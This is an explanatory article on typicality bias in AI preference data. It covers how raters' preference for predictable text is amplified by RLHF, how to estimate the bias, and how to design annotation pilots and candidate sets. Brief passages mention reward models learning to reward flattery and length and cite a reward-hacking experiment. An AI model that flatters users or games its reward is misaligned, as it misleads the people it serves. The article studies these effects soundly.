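# How annotation protocols strengthen or weaken typicality bias in AI preference data

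## What typicality bias is and how it enters preference data

Typicality bias is the tendency of people who judge AI-written text to favour the more predictable of two equally good responses. Developers make a chatbot by taking a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and adjusting it towards responses that people rated highly. If the raters favour familiar text, the adjusted model will too, possibly much more strongly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed this as a cause of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few responses when many would be good. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three produced the same one, in which the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

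### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly raters would score a response. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

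To collect preference data, someone writes a prompt, such as a request for a joke about coffee, and a model generates two or more responses, called the candidate set. A rater picks the better response or scores each one. The collector stores the prompt, the responses and the verdict as one record. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that large, high-quality collections take a lot of money and time. Raters see only a small part of what the language model writes during training, and the reward model scores the rest. Any bias the reward model has learned from the records therefore affects how it scores every response.

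RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely concerned with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, while a separate stage trains models on tasks where a program can check the answer. A rater's taste can affect how a joke, a story or a piece of advice is judged, but not whether a program marks a mathematics answer right or wrong.

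To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) writes this as a loss that shrinks as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's.

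Preference data do not include raters' reasons, so the scores mix a liking for familiar phrasing with a liking for good answers without distinguishing them. A more accurate reward model only reproduces this mixture more closely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about a perfectly estimated reward and adds that the problem persists as the preference data grow.

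### Why raters might favour familiar text

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on four ideas from psychology. One is mere exposure. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, argued that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to make people like it more. His 72 subjects pronounced invented "Turkish" words up to 25 times each, then guessed how good each word's meaning was. The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

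In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed a broader claim about processing fluency: the more easily people can process an object, the more they like it, whether the ease comes from repetition, symmetry or closeness to a prototype.

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) found that people judge a thing to be common when examples come easily to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Most of their subjects thought that K appears more often as the first letter of a word than as the third, though a typical text has about twice as many words with K in third place.

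Finally, Mandler's theory of schema congruity links a person's evaluation of an object to how well it fits the mental category they bring to it. Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1989) tested the theory on new consumer products in *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation*.

Mere exposure and fluency support the hypothesis more directly than availability does, because both are about liking. Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, and in all but 28 pairs, most students preferred the more common word. He granted that the cause could run the other way, with people using pleasant words more. Availability is about how common something seems, and Tversky and Kahneman did not take the further step from "this seems common" to "this seems good".

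Schema congruity theory may even predict the opposite of typicality bias. Three experiments by Meyers-Levy and Tybout fitted Mandler's prediction that products which differ moderately from their category do better than those which match it or clash with it badly. *How Does Incongruity Perception Influence Product Evaluation?* describes the predicted curve as an inverted U. If this applies to AI responses, raters should reward mild surprise and mark down only extreme surprise. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, note a similar contradiction in aesthetics research, where many studies link preference to ease of processing and others link it to difficulty. The psychology therefore makes typicality bias plausible, but preference data is needed to show whether raters of AI responses have it.

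The exceptions to the fluency effect are perhaps more useful than the effect itself to someone designing a data collection. Reber and colleagues describe an experiment in which circles that contrasted sharply with their background looked prettier when people saw them briefly, but not when they saw them for ten seconds. In another, easier-to-process pictures lost their advantage after participants were told that background music might be influencing their feelings. Novices, unlike experts, preferred prototypical chord progressions. Judging circles and chords is very different from judging a paragraph of advice, but an annotation protocol can also alter viewing time, people's beliefs about the source of a feeling, and training.

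### The reward equation

Zhang and colleagues put the hypothesis into one line:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + ε(x) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here r is the score that explains raters' choices, and r_true is the part that reflects how well the response performs its task. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a base model assigns to response y after prompt x. Its logarithm is at most zero and falls as the text becomes less predictable. The typicality weight α sets how much predictability affects raters' choices, so α = 0 means no bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation to pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct, α was clearly above zero.

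The base model stands in for the rater's sense of what is usual. This is reasonable because the model was trained on so much human writing, but a phrase that is predictable to the model can still be strange to a particular person. The equation also uses r_true to represent all of a response's merit. If predictable text is easier to follow, and users value that, then the estimate of α will include some real merit as well as bias.

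Raters pass on other habits besides favoring predictable text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that they tend to choose longer responses and to reward flattery. Length also complicates measuring typicality, because every added token (a word or piece of a word) lowers the total probability of a response. A long answer therefore looks improbable even when each word in it is predictable. For this reason, researchers usually measure typicality as the average log-probability per token, which affects the arithmetic below.

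### How a small lean becomes a large one

In the last step of RLHF, developers look for the model π that earns the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The second term, the KL penalty, keeps the trained model close to the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) gives the solution, which takes only a few lines to derive.

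Divide the expression by −β. Maximising it is then the same as minimising the average of log [π / π_ref] − r/β, which equals the average of log [π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. Now let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all possible responses, so that π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z(x) adds up to 1 and is a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimise becomes the divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x). Training cannot change Z(x), and a divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore

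π_trained(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Next, put the reward equation in place of r. Because exp(a log b) equals b to the power a, the typicality term turns into π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term contributes exp(ε(x)/β), which is the same for every response to the prompt and also appears in Z(x), so it cancels. Two powers of π_ref remain, 1 from the starting model and α/β from the raters, and they add:

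π_trained(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When α = 0, the exponent γ is 1, and training only reweights the base model's responses by quality. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which also shifts probability toward responses that were already likely and away from the rest.

For illustration, suppose the base model gives a coffee joke about a mugging a probability of 0.6 and an equally good one about espresso 0.4, and that β = 0.1. Because the jokes are equally good, the quality term drops out. With α = 0.5, γ is 6, and the trained model produces the mugging joke 0.6⁶ / (0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶) of the time, or about 92%. If α is 0.25 instead, γ falls to 3.5 and the mugging joke's share falls to about 81%. With no bias, its share would stay at 60%.

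The raters behind these figures hardly look biased. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the mugging joke 55% of the time when α is 0.5 and 52.5% of the time when α is 0.25. That difference of about 2.5 percentage points in their choices moves the model's output by eleven points, so a protocol that lowers α is worth having even if it doesn't remove the bias.

Developers could also reach 81% by leaving α at 0.5 and doubling β, since γ depends only on the ratio. But the two remedies have different effects when one joke is better. If the espresso joke has the higher r_true, it becomes as likely as the mugging joke in the trained model's output when its advantage equals (α + β) · log(0.6/0.4), which is 0.24 in the original case. Halving α through better preference data lowers that threshold to 0.14, which makes it easier for a good but unusual response to come through. Doubling β raises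 it to 0.28, because a stronger KL penalty also weakens the effect of quality.

### Where the effect is greatest

The bias has the strongest effect when many answers are about equally good. If r_true is flat across a group of responses, the quality term cancels within the group and their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. Zhang and colleagues call typicality a tiebreaker in such cases, which are common in creative writing. If there are ten equally good jokes, one with a base probability of 19% and nine with 9% each, a model trained with γ = 6 tells the leading joke 91% of the time. Halving α lowers γ to 3.5 and the share to 60%, a much larger effect than it had with two jokes.

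On a factual question, by contrast, the correct answer might be less predictable than the wrong one, at 0.4 against 0.6, but score 2 points higher on r_true. Divided by β = 0.1, that advantage contributes 20 to the exponent in favor of the correct answer, while typicality contributes about 2.4 in favor of the wrong one. The trained model therefore gives the correct answer almost every time, with or without the bias.

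The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The examples apply α to the log-probability of the whole response, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α on per-token averages. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, a per-token α of 0.5 and a β of 0.1 give γ = 1 + 0.5/(20 × 0.1), or 1.25, and the share of the mugging joke rises only from 60% to 62%. Bringing it back to 81% requires lowering β to 0.01. Published estimates of α therefore cannot go directly into the formula, and the damage from a given bias depends on response length and β as well as on the raters. The derivation also assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the KL penalty refers to the same base model that defines typicality. In the pipeline Lambert describes, however, developers start this step from a model already trained to follow instructions.

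*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an experiment that added a likelihood bonus to the reward. The bonus grew with a response's average per-token probability and applied only when an automatic checker had also given the response a positive reward. Average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177, and a quality score dropped from 3.98 to 1.91. The bonus was deliberate and no rater was involved, so this is evidence about how reward affects output. It doesn't show whether the weaker typicality bias in human judgments does comparable harm.

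Typicality bias is not the only thing that narrows a model's output, so a lower α removes only one cause of mode collapse. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) weighted human-written training responses by human preference, and in all four settings the resulting models covered other human responses less well. Randomly reshuffling the same weights reduced coverage at least as much, which suggests that unequal weighting is enough to cause the loss, regardless of what raters prefer. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models were more varied than their target after fine-tuning on example responses.

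### What a data collector controls

The person who runs a preference collection does not choose the base model and seldom sets β. That leaves α, which the collector can influence only through the protocol. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts preference judgments by who makes them, how fine-grained they are and how many objectives they cover. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds the possibility that a rater's state changes during the work and distorts the labels. In practical terms, the collector decides:

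- which candidate responses raters see, and how much these differ from one another
- whether raters compare responses or score each one separately
- what instructions and scoring criteria raters work from
- whether the raters are lay people or experts in the kind of work they judge
- how much time raters have, and how many items they judge in a session
- whether raters judge single responses, or sets and distributions of responses

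## Measuring the bias and testing a change of protocol

To find out whether new instructions or a different pool of raters would reduce typicality bias, a collector has to measure the typicality weight α under both the old protocol and the new one. Anyone with preference data and a base model can do this with the method that Zhang and colleagues used:

1. Pair responses to the same prompt that are equally good by some measure other than the raters' overall preference.
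2. Run both responses through a base model and take the average log-probability per token of each, written ℓ below.
3. Regress the rater's choice on the difference in ℓ.
4. Convert the coefficient into a change in the chance of winning.

Matching on quality does most of the work. Subtract one response's score in the reward equation from the other's, and the noise term cancels. So does r_true, because the responses are equally good. Only typicality remains, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

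P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)]))

This is a logistic regression with a single predictor, the typicality gap, with coefficient α. If one response averages −1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm) and the other averages −2.4, the gap is 0.6. If α is 0.57, the more predictable response wins about 58% of the time.

Scoring texts without their prompts can inflate the measured surprise of short texts. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, at first scored stories without the writing prompt, and a story consisting of the word "Silence" was rated very improbable, at 6.2 nats of surprise per token. A model predicts the opening of a text badly when it has no information about the subject, and a short text has few later tokens to bring down the average. They fixed this by putting the prompt before the story and averaging over the story's tokens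 only.

### The HelpSteer estimate

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs with equal correctness scores and counted the response with the higher helpfulness score as the winner. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. The standard error was about 0.07 in both cases, so a 95% interval around the lower estimate runs from about 0.43 to 0.71, and chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

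They also expressed the result per standard deviation of the typicality gap. One standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM, which they describe as an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points in win probability. That increase compares a response one standard deviation less typical than its rival with a response one standard deviation more typical, which under Llama means going from 41% to 59%. Compared with an even chance, being one standard deviation more typical raises the win probability by about 9 points.

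Zhang and colleagues then used all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor. α fell to 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds ratio per standard deviation rose to 1.80 and 1.83 because the full set contains wider gaps. Dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by α gives a standard deviation under Llama of about 0.62 nats in the matched pairs and 1.29 in the full set. The odds ratio per standard deviation therefore depends on which responses were paired, so a collector who compares protocols with different candidate sets should report α per nat.

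### Typicality rates in four datasets

Most preference datasets have no separate correctness score. For four of them Zhang and colleagues fell back on the typicality rate, the share of pairs in which the preferred response is also the more typical one. They drew 2,500 pairs from each dataset and scored them with five base models:

| Base model | OpenAI TL;DR | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Skywork |
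|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.4% | 57.5% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 59.0% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 58.0% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.3% | 60.2% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.4% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 59.6% |

The paper's text gives the rates as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but the plotted values run from 1.6 to 11.7 points above. Two of the five values for TL;DR, a set of human comparisons of summaries, fall below the stated range. With 2,500 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points either way, so only the lowest of the twenty values, 51.6%, is compatible with no bias.

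The rate also depends on the base model. On TL;DR, it is 4.8 points higher with Llama-3.1-70B than with Qwen3-4B, for the same pairs and labels. That difference is as large as the effect one might hope for from a better protocol, so a collector should choose the base model in advance and use it for both arms of a comparison.

The data can't show that TL;DR had the best protocol, even though it had the lowest rates, because the datasets differ in too many ways. TL;DR contains summaries, while the others mostly contain answers to a wide range of requests. The responses also came from different models, and the raters, instructions and formats differed. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, so its rates don't directly measure human bias. They may well be higher than people's would be, since *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that model judges' verdicts varied more with the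 predictability of a response than human verdicts did. Skywork mixes human and machine labels and includes HelpSteer2, so those two columns are not independent. Only TL;DR and HelpSteer2 have purely human labels.

### What else the estimate may contain

Another weakness of the typicality rates is that nobody matched the pairs on quality. If predictable responses are better on average, an unbiased rater will also choose them more than half the time. The HelpSteer regression is much stronger on this point because it controls for quality, but it measures quality by correctness, and two answers with the same correctness score can still differ in coherence, length and style.

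Suppose such a leftover difference exists, so that among pairs with equal correctness, the more typical response is also better in other respects by κ units of true quality per nat. The regression then returns roughly α + κ, and the annotators' choices alone are not enough to separate the two terms.

Some evidence suggests that κ is positive. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried and failed to build pairs of short stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and scored each story from 1 to 5 for coherence, completeness and fit to the prompt. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones, and the researchers preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. One of the low-scoring, less predictable stories described a clock as a neon display in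 one sentence and a metal ball in the next. A rater who marks that story down for the contradiction is not showing a bias toward the familiar. But eight pairs is a very small sample, four of the pairs deliberately had extreme gaps in predictability, and the researchers did the rating themselves.

Length is probably the more serious confounder. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer response was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Those figures are about as far above chance as the typicality rates. Longer responses also tend to have higher per-token averages, because later words are easier to predict once the model has seen the earlier ones. A preference for length could therefore explain some of the apparent preference for typicality. Nik Khah and Bahreini controlled for length by adding the difference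 in log length to their regression as a second predictor, and anyone re-analysing HelpSteer could easily do the same. Style needs a similar control, since lists and stock openings may be both popular and predictable.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides a rough check on how much of the link between likelihood and preference is due to quality. It collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and found that language models' likelihood scores correlated less strongly with the average human rating among responses of similar quality. This is consistent with κ accounting for part of the raw association. The evidence is weak, though, because the similar-quality responses were selected by their human ratings, and narrowing the range of one variable usually weakens its correlation with others.

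More preference data of the same kind would not determine how much bias all raters share. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves this for a model in which each rater has a personal bias toward some attribute, such as length. In that model, every predicted choice stays the same if every rater's bias rises by some amount and the true quality of every response with the attribute falls by the same amount. If the raters have judged enough pairs in common, their votes can be used to estimate how much more biased one is than another, but not the level of bias they share. Determining that level requires outside information, such as a correctness score or judgments from people known to be unbiased.

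The estimate is also a poor guide to how strongly the bias will affect the trained model, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to per-token averages rather than to whole responses. For responses of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 give an exponent γ of only 1.03. When responses differ in length, the per-token α can't be converted exactly to a whole-response value.

### Bias that training adds

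When a trained model produces stale text, the people who collected the preference data may blame the raters for a problem that arose during training. Training on preference data can exaggerate a weak pattern in the labels. If it undoes the effect of a protocol change, the full benefit of that change won't be visible in the model's output.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of people and reward models on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote a response to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and at +0.36 with those of a reward model trained on Skywork data.

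This is evidence of a mismatch, but it doesn't show that training tripled a human preference. On average, people slightly disliked the features, while the reward models liked them. The people who judged the rewritten pairs also didn't provide the training labels. These new raters preferred the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, and the reward models preferred it 47.5% of the time. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the response with jargon had won 54.4% of the time when its rival had none. The reward models were therefore closer to the labels they learned from than to the new raters, and if anything favoured jargon less often than those labels did. People and reward models favoured lists about equally often. Estimates from human samples of 100 pairs also have a margin of error of about 10 points.

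To isolate the bias that training adds, one has to compare a model with the labels it was trained on. Wang and colleagues cite measurements that do this for length, in which a mild imbalance in the data became a strong correlation between length and reward in the reward models. Their own reward model, trained on Skywork, picked the correct response 87.6% of the time when that response was longer or more richly formatted, and 42.4% of the time when it was plainer.

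Equally strong biases in preference labels can have very different effects on a model's output. Ferrara and colleagues worked with MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 identified people, who favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting almost equally strongly (0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds). They trained a small model on these judgments with direct preference optimization, which does not use a separate reward model. Its answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens, but the share with Markdown rose by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the uncertainty across training runs. A collector therefore cannot use the strength of a bias in the labels to predict how much training will change the output.

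Amplification isn't inevitable, either. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several recent reward models, trained on data curated to remove length bias, overcorrected and gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy.

No one yet seems to have compared the labels with the reward model for typicality itself. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) leaves a full comparison of reward scores with log-probabilities to future work. Fein and colleagues came close when they correlated the scores of five reward models with the likelihood of 4,800 responses under ten language models. The average correlations were about 0.1, though some were 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. But the team first subtracted the typical likelihood across the other models, which removes the predictability shared by all the models. The remainder measures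 how close a response is to one particular model's style.

The missing check, whether the reward model adds typicality bias of its own, needs no new raters. A reward model's scores are already in log-odds, so a collector can regress the difference in reward on the typicality gap for held-out pairs and compare the slope with the α estimated from human choices on the same pairs. If the slope is clearly larger, the reward model has added bias.

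### Designing a pilot

Comparing two protocols is more reliable than any single estimate of α, provided that raters judge the same pairs under both. The leftover quality difference κ depends on the responses, so it is the same in each arm. The two regressions return roughly α₁ + κ and α₂ + κ, which differ by α₁ − α₂. A collector can therefore find out which protocol is less biased without a perfect measure of quality. Ferrara and colleagues' result has the same structure, with raters in place of protocols, because the choices determine the differences between raters but not their common level.

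This comparison works only if raters pay equal attention to quality in both arms. Suppose the typicality rate is 58% under the current protocol and 54% under the new one. The new protocol may have halved the bias, or it may have tired or confused raters so much that half their judgments were random clicks. Random clicks have a typicality rate of 50%, so mixing them evenly with judgments at the old 58% rate would also give 54%.

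The pilot therefore needs some extra pairs in which one response is plainly better, for instance because the other contains a planted error. If raters choose the better response as often as before, carelessness is unlikely to explain the fall in the typicality rate. Nik Khah and Bahreini used such a check on model judges, which had to prefer a story to a scrambled copy of itself in at least 80% of pairs. Human raters need a subtler test. In the regression, the collector can compare α with the coefficient on a known difference in quality. Carelessness shrinks both coefficients, while a real reduction in bias shrinks only α.

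**How many pairs.** Take first a design with separate samples, in which each pair appears in only one arm. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ with a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of pairs in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.58 and p₂ = 0.54, the bracket is 0.2436 + 0.2484 = 0.492 and the squared difference is 0.0016. This gives an n of about 2,400 per arm, or a total of 4,800 judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per submission, each covering one pair. At that rate, the pilot would cost about $4,800 before fees.

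The number of pairs needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. If a protocol removed the bias completely, taking the rate from 58% to 50%, a test would need about 600 pairs per arm to detect the change. Detecting a fall to 56% would require about 9,600. Small pilots can therefore detect only large improvements, and a null result from 300 pairs is no reason to abandon a protocol.

When raters judge every pair under both protocols, the pairs that get the same verdict both times don't affect the measured difference between the protocols. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on d, the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differ. It is roughly 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)², where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding. If the two verdicts on a pair were unrelated, d would be about 0.49 and the test would again need about 2,400 pairs, each judged twice. More consistent raters lower d,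 which reduces the number of pairs needed.

Annotators are not very consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. That makes d about 0.32 even with no change of protocol, and the requirement becomes about 1,570 pairs, or 3,140 judgments. A typicality pilot would probably need more, because the people in that experiment were notably inconsistent on pairs where they had called one response only slightly better, and most pairs matched on quality are of that kind.

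If the same person judges a pair under both protocols, the sessions should be some days apart, and half the raters should start with the new protocol. But a rater who has read an instruction not to reward familiar phrasing will still know it when judging under the old protocol. For changes like this, the collector should randomly assign different people to each protocol and give both groups the same pairs.

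**Clustering.** The formulas treat judgments as independent, but judgments from the same person resemble each other. If each rater judges m pairs, and a share ρ of the variation in the outcome lies between raters, the collector has to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a modest illustrative value of ρ = 0.02, the 2,400 rises to about 2,850 at ten pairs per rater, about 4,800 at fifty, and about 8,900 at MultiPref's average of 136 judgments per person. The same number of judgments therefore gives a much more precise estimate when it is spread across many raters. If each rater works under both protocols, most of the increase in sample size is unnecessary, because a rater's preference for typical text affects both protocols alike. Raters may still respond differently to the change, so the analysis should cluster its standard errors by rater.

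Pairs also cluster by prompt. Nik Khah and Bahreini had 200 pairs per judge but only ten prompts, so they resampled whole prompts to get their intervals. The judges' measured preference for predictable stories hardly grew with training, but the intervals still included growth of about 5 percentage points on the widest pairs. A pilot with one or two pairs from each of many hundreds of prompts avoids this problem.

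**Choosing informative pairs.** With α at 0.57, the more typical response has a 51% chance of winning when the typicality gap is 0.1 nats, and a 64% chance when the gap is 1 nat. Pairs with tiny gaps cost as much to judge but give almost no information about the bias. However, choosing pairs for their wide gaps exaggerates the gaps, since some are wide by chance. To correct for this, Nik Khah and Bahreini selected pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gaps on the other half, and the average gap fell from 0.26 to 0.18 nats. Choosing very wide gaps also brings back the broken stories, so someone should read a sample of the pairs before paying for judgments.

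The main analysis can then be a single regression on all the judgments, with terms for the typicality gap, the length difference, any quality scores, and the typicality gap under the new protocol. The coefficient of the last term is the change in α. Unlike the typicality rate, this estimate uses the size of each gap. The collector should also decide beforehand how to handle ties, because letting raters call two responses equal will remove the pairs on which typicality has the most influence.

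These methods don't work unchanged for a pilot that varies the candidate set, because the two arms then contain different pairs and κ no longer cancels. Such a pilot has to rely on matching for quality, with all the weaknesses described above.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed one element of a human annotation protocol and measured the effect on typicality. In the closest experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini used models as judges. They showed seven versions of two 7-billion-parameter models the same 200 story pairs per family and asked either which story was better or which was more creative.

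The change of wording had no consistent effect. One untrained model favored the more predictable story by 5.7 percentage points per nat when asked for the better one, and by 9.6 points when asked for the more creative one. A trained model from the other family favored the less predictable story, by 7.6 and 12.0 points respectively. By comparison, the HelpSteer estimate for people is about 14 points per nat near an even chance. The word "creative" also made the judging unreliable. When asked for the more creative text, one model chose a scrambled copy over the original story 87% of the time. Every pair compared stories from two different stages of training, so a preference for predictable text could not be separated from a preference for the output of a particular stage. People may react quite differently to the same change of wording.

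Testing whether typicality has a different weight in ratings of single responses than in pairwise comparisons might not require new raters. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 judgments of pairs on the same 50 prompts, with 25 people per item, and computed likelihood scores for the responses. The regression above could be used to estimate the typicality weight separately for each type of judgment.

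## Choosing which candidate responses raters see

Raters can only choose among the responses in front of them. Suppose one group of users wants a chatbot to answer "I'm struggling with a loss" with words about faith, and another wants secular comfort. If the model that writes the candidates almost always produces secular replies, the preference data will contain hardly any comparisons between the two kinds, and more rating will not reveal what the first group wants. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, use this example to argue that preference collection has largely overlooked the choice of candidates. (Lily Zhang, the first author, is not the Jiayi Zhang who led the work on typicality bias.)

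The source of the candidates also determines how much they differ in typicality, and so how many labels typicality bias can decide. A more varied set better reveals what people want, but it also lets the bias decide more labels.

### Three ways to fill a candidate set

The usual method is temperature sampling. The model receives the same prompt four times and writes four replies, none of which affects the others, so the probability of the whole set is a simple product:

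p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x) · p(y₃|x) · p(y₄|x)

A model that writes one kind of reply 96% of the time will fill 85% of its sets with that kind alone.

Raising the temperature often fails to produce more varied candidates. Temperature divides the gaps between the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, and some of those gaps are very large. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option, and the favourite sometimes led by over 14 nats. At a temperature of 2, a lead of 14 nats is still 7 nats, or odds of about 1,100 to 1.

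A collector can also draw each candidate from a different model. PRISM, a public dataset of 1,500 people's conversations about values, took its opening candidates from 21 models. The draws are still independent, so this adds variety only as much as the models differ.

In negatively correlated sampling, one model writes the whole set in a single output. Each response then depends on the ones before it:

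p(y₁|x′) · p(y₂|x′, y₁) · p(y₃|x′, y₁, y₂) · p(y₄|x′, y₁, y₂, y₃)

Here x′ is the user's prompt plus a request for variety. Once the model has written a secular reply, another secular reply becomes less likely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", followed by a line about marking where each response starts. The instruction doesn't name any particular value. When they later collected preferences from people, they added that each response had to make sense on its own and could not open with a label such as "From Y perspective".

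One test prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" With temperature sampling, all four of GPT-4o's replies began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one reply offered to talk through the postponed task, a second suggested trying it for five minutes, and a third defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

Other work supports asking for all the candidates in one prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that requested one answer, two answers or all the answers together, and the last produced the most diverse sets. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked for several responses, each with a probability, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did. Their prompt can also ask for responses with a probability below 0.10, which probably suits jokes and stories better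 than asking for "diverse values". They warn that quality drops when one prompt asks for too many responses, but a set of four is small.

### How alike the candidates are

Researchers usually measure similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Two texts score close to 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

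*Artificial Hivemind* used this measure on 25 models, each of which answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, run at a temperature of 2, 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

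Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is the weak point. Randomly paired responses mostly answer different requests, so they share no topic or vocabulary, and any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the team had sorted the ideas. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison implied.

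The reply also disputes the best-known example in the original paper, in which the models' metaphors for time formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 models. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%, and there were many rarer images, such as pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Time was also one of the least diverse of the twelve topics they tried. Their most basic objection is that nobody had measured how much people's answers to the same requests would resemble one another.

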